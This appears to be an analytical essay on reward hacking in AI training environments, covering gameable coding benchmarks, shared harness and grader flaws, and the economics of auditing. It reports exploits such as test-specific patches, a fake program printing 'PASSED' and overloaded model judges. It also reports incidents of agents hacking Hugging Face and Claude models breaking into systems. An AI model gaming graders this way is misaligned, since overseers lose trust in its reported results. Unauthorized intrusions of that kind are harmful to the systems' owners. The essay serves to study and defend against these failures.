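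Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected. They kept going for days because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Yudelson and Ivanov's models usually gave up after one attempt, so their limited transfer may reflect those models' lack of persistence more than how gaming carries over in general. Developers want persistence for long tasks, and sound environments can teach it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls persistence valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment.

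No one has shown that flawed training tasks caused the attack, and METR did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, but there is some suggestive evidence. NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that in May, agents in training contacted one another for help with difficult tasks, some of which they could not complete without misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some of them earned reward afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that its training may have reinforced behaviour that contributed to the incident.

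The scoring of the July test may also have encouraged cheating directly. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so trying to cheat couldn't lower its score. This could explain some of the behaviour even if the agents hadn't learned a habit of cheating in training, but only if they already tended to pursue high scores.

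To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to retrain a model without the suspect tasks and see whether it behaves differently. METR has called for experiments of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

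## Flaws shared by mass-produced environments

How much gaming a model learns from a collection of environments depends on how many of the tasks can be gamed and whether one trick works on many of them. In the most quoted estimate, an attacker found incorrect patches that passed for 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gupta and Joshi took this figure from the June 2026 version of Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Rajan has since checked the patches more strictly and lowered the estimate to 22.4%.

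### Searching for wrong patches that pass

For each of 49 tasks, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 a bug report, the tests that a repair had to pass and the first 30 lines of the engineers' fix, and asked it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model produced a passing patch on 14 tasks. For the revised version, Rajan compared each of these patches with the engineers' fix, first line by line and then by running both on the same inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was the engineers' fix, which left 11 tasks. One of the remaining patches checked which test was calling it and behaved correctly only for that test.

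Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from two of its twelve repositories, and dropped one that didn't run properly. The remaining 49 aren't a random sample. If they were, a 95% interval would run from about 13% to 36%. The result also depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong, since a patch that behaves differently from the engineers' fix may be a valid alternative. A stricter count includes only patches that differ on a case the bug report describes.

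| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that differs from the fix | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to reinforcement learning, because a model in training doesn't normally see the fix. But such a model makes far more than three attempts.

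The June version also reported that at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a set of coding environments made for training, were gameable, based on 4 of 16 usable tasks from a sample of 20. For two of the four, the attacker's descriptions suggest that its passing patches did what the real fix does, and Rajan no longer has the full files to test this. The count is therefore between two and four, which in such a small sample is consistent with true rates from about 4% to 50%.

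Rajan's results on repair are also discouraging. A language model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of those that gave a clear result (65 of 105) also rejected the engineers' fix. Tests written this way can therefore easily replace a false positive with a false negative. A second model judged whether each test worked, and by its verdicts seven gameable tasks had been repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one of the seven had.

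### Flaws in expensive, curated sets

SWE-bench Verified is the product of an expensive audit. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering 138 of the 500 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't specify, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

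OpenAI chose tasks that its model failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be applied to the whole set. But even if none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, about 16% of the set would be. The flawed tests mostly reject correct solutions, whereas Rajan looked for tests that accept wrong ones, so both audits can be right about the same benchmark.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark). In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The agents named weak tests as the problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers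 named them as the main problem in 9.4%.

These reviews may have missed many weak tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, including 33 whose tests were too weak. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, and confirmed a wrong but passing patch on 23 of them. One task called for a program that rewrites search queries, and the passing patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. An engineer reading a test can spot a requirement missing from the instructions more easily than everything the test fails to check, and an attacker has to find only one such gap.

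Some newer benchmarks did much better under the same kind of attack. Rajan confirmed wrong solutions that passed on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and on 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests command-line work. Models that aren't trying to cheat submit such solutions less often than attackers do. Among 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, though this is a lower bound. Training can make such solutions more common, because it rewards any that pass.

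### How one flaw reaches thousands of tasks

Builders who produce environments in bulk reuse as much as they can. A template may supply hundreds of tasks that differ only in names and numbers. One harness runs all the attempts, one model writes the tests, and another may judge the answers. A mistake in any of these parts affects every task that depends on it.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case in which an exploit scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. All three benchmarks ran their tests in a container that the model or its patch could alter, and based their scores on the output. Dan and colleagues found that a script could earn full marks on SWE-Bench Pro's original harness without editing any source code, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Open internet access was another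 shared flaw. A frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those when the researchers blocked the site.

These benchmarks use real code from many projects, so varied tasks don't protect a collection from a flaw in the harness. The same is true of mathematics problems that share an answer checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A model can also learn bad habits from a harness that accepts no wrong answers. Auriel W lists harnesses that return a default value when a request times out, so the model never learns to retry, and harnesses that carry files or settings over from one attempt to the next.

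Shared judges fail in similar ways. *Gaia2* (2026) describes the exploit that forced the builders of ARE to patch their grader. In search tasks, where a successful attempt usually makes only one change to the environment, the model learned to fill that change with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model judging the content and led it to pass wrong answers. Adding judges has limited benefit because different models make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading judge models together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

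### Twenty templates and 10,000 tasks

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 tasks from 20 templates, 500 from each. Every template has an independent 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, which all its tasks inherit. The expected number of gameable tasks is 500, or 5%, the same as if each of the 10,000 tasks had its own independent 5% chance. But the actual number varies much more. If m independent parts each serve an equal number of tasks, the standard deviation of the gameable share is

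√(0.05 × 0.95 / m)

| Independent parts | Tasks served by each | Expected gameable share | Standard deviation | Chance of no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harness | 10,000 | 5% | 21.8 points | 95% |
| 20 templates | 500 | 5% | 4.9 points | 36% |
| 1,000 small generators | 10 | 5% | 0.7 points | Almost none |
| 10,000 separate tasks | 1 | 5% | 0.2 points | Almost none |

With 20 templates, there is a 36% chance that none has these flaws, a 38% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that at least two do, which makes at least 1,000 tasks gameable. If each task were written separately, the number of gameable tasks would nearly always be between about 450 and 550. A vendor's average flaw rate is therefore a poor predictor of how many flawed tasks a buyer will get in one delivery of template-made tasks.

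Real flaws rarely affect every task made from a template. Suppose the correlation between flaws in two tasks from the same template is only 0.1, where 1 would mean that the tasks are always either both flawed or both sound. The variance is then about 51 times (1 + 499 × 0.1) as large as for independent tasks, and the standard deviation is about 1.6 points. Fewer than 200 independent tasks would give the same variance as these 10,000. Auditors usually report a single flaw rate for a collection, which isn't enough to estimate this correlation.

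More seriously, a shared flaw lets a model use one discovery to earn reward on many tasks. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stumbling on an exploit in any rollout of a flawed task, and each task gets 320 rollouts, as in Mechanize's estimate. With 500 gameable tasks, the expected number of discoveries before training reinforces any of them is 1.6, whether or not the tasks share a flaw. But a discovery works on only one task if every flaw is different, and on all 500 if the flaws come from one template, which gives training many more chances to strengthen the exploit.

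### Audits of environment generators

The best evidence on synthetic tasks comes from the training data for the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers used SWE-smith, a system that inserts bugs into working code, has a language model describe them and keeps rollouts whose repairs pass the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the repairs that weren't identical to the original code, and 19.4% gave a different result from the original on a case that the bug description mentioned. Most of these differences looked harmless, such as a change in the order of results, but a language model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 repairs to be wrong. Estimates using two model reviewers ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases.

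The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, where the fixes come from real projects. This small difference doesn't show that synthetic bugs have worse tests, since the audits covered different repositories. The wrong repairs in the SWE-smith data had little in common. One made an exception for the exact value in a test, and another checked for the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. They seem to exploit gaps in particular tests more than a flaw in the generator. A cheap generator can therefore have a substantial error rate without training models to use one trick that works everywhere, although a model that imitates many such repairs might still learn to look for what the tests leave out.

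When a generator also writes the graders, they may wrongly reject valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write graders for 222 tasks and tested the graders on 4,993 cases, including unusual valid solutions and attacks. All the models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections analysed came from graders that accepted no solution at all. A pass-rate filter would remove those tasks but keep tasks whose graders reject only some valid approaches.

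The models often tested their graders before submitting them, but their test solutions were based on the same mistaken assumptions as the graders. DeepSeek's generator has this weakness too, so its 1,827 environments may be less independent than their number suggests.

The quality of a grader also depends on the software that guides the model. In their own experiments, Zhang, Bai and colleagues used one model with seven general-purpose coding agents to write graders for a customer-service benchmark. The graders' agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Developers can therefore improve all future graders by improving this software, but a mistake in it can also affect all of them.

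Developers who audit their own generators tend not to check whether a wrong solution could pass. *NexForge* (2026), which generates agent tasks, inspected a sample only for clear descriptions, complete materials, working software, suitable difficulty and leaks of internal files. Most tasks scored at least 4 on every measure and none scored below 3. The outside checks in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, on 720 tasks from 120 sites, likewise tested only whether tasks could be completed. They showed that the pipeline's own checker had wrongly marked 12.4% of tasks on unrepaired sites as feasible, compared with 2.3% after repair.

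### One repair for many tasks

Shared code makes flaws more dangerous, but it also makes them much easier to remove. In the example with 20 templates, a careful audit of each template covers all 10,000 tasks, and repairing a flawed template fixes 500 of them. If the tasks were independent, 20 audits would find one gameable task on average and leave about 499. Auditors have to choose one task from each template, though, because 20 tasks picked at random would come from only about 13 of the templates.

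Audits also miss some flaws. If each audit catches a flaw 80% of the time, the expected number of gameable tasks falls from 500 to 100, and the chance that no flaw remains rises from 36% to 82%. In the other 18% of cases, at least 500 gameable tasks remain, and the buyer may trust those tasks more because somebody has checked them.

In SWE-Bench Pro, the same repair often applied to many tasks. On 253 tasks, the harness ran every test in the repository and sometimes ran out of time or memory, so Dan and colleagues restricted it to the relevant tests. On 239 tasks, it could start as many as 128 processes and crash before running any tests, so they set a limit of four. Correcting the program that reads JavaScript test results fixed 47 more. They also removed the repositories' later history from every image and began grading each patch in a fresh container, which blocks the fake Python program.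 In *Gaia2*, adding the same check on answer style to every task stopped the exploit in later training runs.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested how much one uniform repair reduces cheating. They first asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and found exploits on 409, or 22%. They then moved the grader for each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate container and copied over only the files the model was supposed to produce. Next, a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repeatedly attacked each task and repaired the flaws it found. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully when told to.

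| Version of the tasks | No help | Given a list of known exploits | Shown the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated attacks and repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the known exploits and more than half of the successful attacks made without help. It hardly hindered an attacker who could read the grader's code, because the remaining weaknesses were in the checks themselves. These weaknesses often differ from task to task, and a single task can have several. On one task, the models could pass by faking a software package, a running process or a program, and blocking one of these left the others open. Repeated repair clearly helped, and Opus 5 still found honest solutions in 91% of attempts, compared with 93% before.

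A mistaken repair to shared code also spreads to every task that uses it. If a new test rejects correct work, as most of the repair tests with a clear verdict in Rajan's audit did, adding it to a template would break 500 tasks at once. Builders can catch the worst of these mistakes by rerunning known solutions. For all 642 tasks they kept, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the engineers' fix passed and an empty patch failed. These checks would miss a repair that rejects valid solutions different from the engineers' own.

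Many flaws have no shared cause to repair. In 141 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. The missing detail differed from task to task, and could be a particular value or the order of a list, for example. Dan and colleagues rewrote the instructions for 119 of these tasks and discarded the other 22.

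## Splitting a budget between building and auditing

One repair to shared code can fix hundreds of tasks, but a flaw peculiar to one task takes someone's time to find and fix. A lab could spend that money on more tasks instead. To compare the options, let b be the cost of building a task, k the cost of the compute used to train on it over its lifetime, and a the cost of auditing it, including any repair. A budget B then buys

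B / (b + k) unaudited tasks, or B / (b + k + a) audited tasks

The table shows the results for a budget of $3 million and audits at $300 each.

| Kind of task | b | k | Unaudited tasks | Audited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | $500 | $2,400 | 1,034 | 937 |
| Cheap | $20 | $50 | 42,857 | 8,108 |

All these inputs are illustrative. The $2,400 is Erdil and colleagues' estimate, and the $500 is within the $200 to $2,000 range that people in the industry gave Barber and Denain. The cheap task represents a short puzzle that a program generates and a model can attempt in few tokens.

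Auditing every task reduces the number of tasks a fixed budget covers by 9% if the tasks are expensive and by 81% if they are cheap. Two people can therefore disagree about auditing and both be right about their own tasks if one is thinking of long coding tasks and the other of generated puzzles.

The contrast depends on charging $300 for the audit in both cases, which makes sense if the audit is mostly human work. If it consists of rollouts, its cost falls along with k. For example, 64 attempts to find an exploit would add a fifth to the 320 lifetime rollouts in Mechanize's estimate. Those attempts would cost $480 for the expensive task and $10 for the cheap one, or 17% and 14% of what each task already costs.

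An audit can also save compute by catching broken tasks before training. Suppose a share r of unaudited tasks teach the model nothing and the audit repairs them all. The audited collection then has more useful tasks if

r > a / (b + k + a)

This threshold is 9.4% for the expensive tasks and 81% for the cheap ones. If auditors discard broken tasks instead of repairing them, r has to exceed a / k, which is 12.5% for the expensive tasks. For the cheap tasks, such an audit can never pay for itself, because it costs six times as much as the compute it could save. A lab can also save much of this compute without an audit by dropping tasks that no rollout passes.

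### Adding grading errors and exploits

The number of useful tasks isn't the only thing that matters, because extra tasks help less and less, and gameable tasks can do harm. A simple formula for the value of a collection of N tasks includes both effects:

V = (J × N)^β × (1 − D)

J is the pass rate of correct attempts minus the pass rate of incorrect ones, so random errors that reduce J to 0.8 make 1,000 tasks as useful as 800 with a perfect grader. The exponent β sets how quickly returns diminish. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the gain from training at β = 1 and raises it by 23% at β = 0.3. D is the share of that gain the lab loses because the model learns to exploit graders.

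If graders misjudge 10% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones at random, and the audit repairs 80% of flaws of every kind, J rises from 0.8 to 0.96. For the expensive tasks, J × N rises from 828 to 900, so auditing is worthwhile even if no task is gameable. For the cheap tasks, it falls from about 34,300 to 7,800. Random errors alone would justify auditing the cheap tasks only if graders misjudged more than about 42% of each kind of attempt. Diminishing returns alone can't change either result, because the larger number stays larger when both are raised to the same power.

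Exploits can change the result because they reduce the value of the whole collection. The table shows how large D must be without an audit for auditing to be the better choice. The column for expensive tasks assumes no random errors, because auditing is always better when there are random errors.

| β | Extra gain from doubling the tasks | Expensive tasks | Cheap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 11% | 81% |
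| 0.5 | 41% | 6% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 4% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1% | 17% |

Auditing cheap tasks at $300 each therefore makes sense only if gaming does a lot of damage, though the damage needed is much smaller if extra tasks add little. The evidence on β is thin. In the RACES experiment, using 300 environments singly instead of 50 raised the gain from 1.0 to 1.2 points, which would put β at about 0.1. But chance could explain that difference, and the number of problems stayed fixed. D could take almost any value. Weak Python tests reduced the performance of Zhang's small models by about 0.2 points, while some models in Countdown-Code got worse at the puzzles as cheating spread. A lab may also count a model's tendency to cheat after release as part of D, even if its benchmark scores don't fall.

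If 5% of the cheap tasks are gameable, the unaudited collection contains about 2,140 gameable tasks and the audited one about 80. The table assumes that the audit cuts the damage to a fifth, as it does the share of gameable tasks. If damage instead depends on the number of gameable tasks, as in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the audit reduces it by 96%, but this only lowers the threshold at β = 0.3 from 41% to 37%.

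Making audits cheaper has a much larger effect. If the cheap tasks come from 20 templates, a lab can spend $3,000 auditing each template and still afford 42,000 tasks, only 2% fewer than without audits. This removes flaws that tasks inherit from their template, but not flaws specific to one task. To find those, a lab could screen every task automatically for $3 and pay $300 to audit only the most suspicious tenth. Screening and auditing would then cost an average of $33 per task, and the budget would buy 29,126 tasks.

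### What a clean sample shows

A lab can also audit a random sample to find out whether a collection is worth buying. If a share g of the tasks is gameable, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is

(1 − g)^n

If 1% of tasks are gameable, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing none of them. So if auditors check 300 random tasks and find no flaw, the lab can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the gameable share. One flaw in the sample would raise the bound to about 1.6%. At $300 per audit, the sample costs $90,000, or 3% of the budget, which leaves enough for about 41,600 cheap tasks. With a 1% bound, about 416 of those could still be gameable.

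The bound of 1% holds only if the audit misses nothing, and some auditors miss more than others. Rajan found flaws in about 2.6 times as many SWE-bench Verified tasks with Sonnet 5.5 as with the weaker Sonnet 4. If the stronger model found every flaw, the weaker one caught about 39% of them, so finding no flaws in a sample of 300 with the weaker model would support a bound of only about 2.6%. A future model may find flaws that both models missed.

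The calculation also assumes independent flaws. Suppose 300 sampled tasks come from 20 templates, 15 from each, and the lab wants to predict the quality of the vendor's next delivery, which will use new templates. If flaws in tasks from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (15 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.4

The 300 tasks then give as much information as 125 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 2.4%. If tasks from the same template are either all flawed or all sound, the 300 tasks give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the bound is 14%.

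Shared flaws make the collection already on offer easier to audit if the lab samples by template, but a simple random sample can miss a small template. If a flawed template supplies 50 of 10,000 tasks, 300 random picks have a 22% chance of including none of them. The lab should therefore audit at least one task from every template, then use the remaining audits for large templates and for flaws that differ between tasks.

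Counting rollouts instead of tasks leads to a similar mistake. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 rollouts that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at one task. The rate of 0.09% per rollout makes the sample look more informative than it is, because thousands of attempts at the same few hundred tasks provide little evidence about tasks outside the sample.

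### The precedent of buying another label

Researchers faced a similar choice when they began to pay online workers to label training data. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared two purchases. A new example costs C_U for the material and C_L for a label, while another label for an old example costs only C_L. If three workers each label correctly with probability p, the majority is right with probability

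p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. It has no effect when accuracy is 50%, and it lowers accuracy from 40% to 35%, so extra labels help only if workers are right more than half the time.

To test when the extra accuracy is worth the money, Sheng and colleagues randomly flipped labels in 12 datasets, trained decision trees on them and tested the trees on correct labels. Even when unlabelled examples were free, in one dataset with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, relabelling those examples helped more than adding new ones. With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, new examples helped more, because the tree still had much to learn from them. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, buying five labels per example halved the number of examples the same budget could cover. At 60% accuracy, five labels per example still did better than single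 labels on 11 datasets and tied on the twelfth.

Choosing which examples to relabel raised accuracy further. Accuracy averaged 73.7% when additional labels were spread evenly across all examples, and 79.5% when they went to examples for which both the existing labels and the trained models' predictions were uncertain. A simpler rule, relabelling wherever workers had disagreed, eventually improved the labels less than spreading them evenly, because it relabelled a few examples many times and never returned to those that workers had unanimously labelled wrong. An auditor who checks only tasks on which automatic graders disagree would likewise miss tasks on which the graders agree but are wrong.

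In the budget model, a new expensive task costs $2,900, almost ten times as much as an audit. That ratio favours checking more strongly than the prices Sheng and colleagues tested. But auditing a cheap task costs more than building four new ones. Their experiments didn't cover that situation, since another label for an existing example never cost more than a new labelled example.

The analogy is also limited because Sheng and colleagues introduced errors independently and assumed that every example was equally easy to label. They expected real workers to make correlated errors. Running a flawed test suite five times gives the same wrong verdict five times, so an audit needs a different source of evidence, such as an attacker, a reference solution or a person who reads the task.

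Later work supports spending on both new labels and relabelling. In *ActiveLab* (2023), a program could relabel old examples or label new ones, and there were far more unlabelled examples than its budget could cover. At every error rate tested, it did at least as well as a program that could only label new examples, and relabelling seemed vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 with weak ones at 10 cents, averaging results over five classification tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. With a large budget, the lab can buy enough good labels to bring the model close to its best performance, so adding weak labels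 gains little.

Here, money could always buy more good labels. In the image-caption experiments, the supply of good data was fixed and the model was trained on it repeatedly, which may explain why more compute favoured looser filtering there instead. Greenblatt doubts that labs can always buy more good environments. If he is right, a richer lab may run out of audited tasks and have to add unaudited ones.

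### What audits and repairs have cost

Using a language model to look for flaws costs only a few cents per task. Rajan paid $1.43 in model fees for the Sonnet 4 attack on 50 tasks, about 3 cents each, and $3.32 for two runs with the stronger Sonnet 5.5. Comparing 873 repairs in the SWE-smith training data with the original code cost $45.88, about 5 cents each. These sums leave out people's time and the computers that ran the tests, but even ten times as much would add less than 1% to the cost of a $70 task.

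Reliable repair is harder. The June version of Rajan's paper reported that a model had repaired nine of eleven tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per repair. But another model had judged those repairs, and running the tests confirmed only one of the seven claimed repairs to gameable tasks. A lab that trusted the verdicts would have trained on the other six. Checking each new test by running it worked much better on the SWE-smith data, where 290 of 324 known wrong repairs now have a test that rejects them and accepts the original code. Each such test blocks one known exploit but may leave others open.

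Human audits cost more and still miss flaws. Dan and colleagues' overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours for 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $55 per task, well below the $300 in the model. After the overhaul, Rajan found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

The assumption that an audit repairs 80% of flaws may be too optimistic. After Zeng and colleagues ran their automatic cycle of attack and repair, Claude Opus 5 could no longer exploit 201 of the 295 tasks it had exploited before (68%), given three new attempts at each. At that repair rate, gaming would have to destroy 46% of the gain, instead of 41%, before auditing the cheap tasks was worth the cost at β = 0.3.

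An audit also loses value as the model improves. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before training, then had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run as the system became more capable. One dataset returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. If a lab had to spend the $300 per task on auditing again in each of five runs, the $3 million would buy only 681 expensive tasks or 1,910 cheap ones. Repeated audits probably cost less than that, because the developers could look for flaws in rollouts they were already paying for.

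Auditing until nothing more turns up doesn't guarantee sound tasks either. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that attacked Xiaomi's training environments repeatedly, with repairs between rounds, until it found no successful exploit in any of them. But *Avalon-M1* lists MiMo's public coding environment among those that leaked answers, because the model could read reference solutions on a branch of the repository. Either Xiaomi's agent missed the leak, or the public version differed from the one it had attacked.

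### Anthropic's freeze and pause

The budget model assumes that money is the only limit on how many audits a lab can buy. At $100 an hour, a $300 audit is three hours of work, so auditing 8,108 cheap tasks would take about 24,300 hours, or 12 years for one full-time person. Auditing the 937 expensive tasks would take that person less than a year and a half.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment, but a person had to decide on each flag. Reward hacks and misconfigurations accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training.

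In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and asked the owners of environments to test and repair them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated each only after a fix. That share is slightly above the 9.4% at which auditing the expensive tasks pays for itself in the model. The comparison is loose, because a flagged environment may still have been useful for training, and some of the flaws may have made training worse.

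Finding a flaw in a task late can cost more than the task is worth. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model had begun to write notes to a reviewer, even on tasks that didn't mention one, and to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Losing three days of a 60-day run, for example, would waste 5% of its compute, including the compute used on sound tasks.

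The pause that Anthropic announced on 31 August was a separate measure. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, the company stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it did so to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which models act. The pause was therefore meant mainly to contain misbehaving models, and less to correct what graders reward. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the announcement, but some environments still needed manual review.

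In August, Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the break-ins. It had tested this idea with Hacker-Opus, which it trained on 80 real environments known to be gameable. In a later, more cautious assessment, Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in one incident, when the model dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet. Such reasoning had not become more common during the company's reinforcement learning runs. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct made it less common, so spending on them may also reduce harm that an audit of graders would miss.
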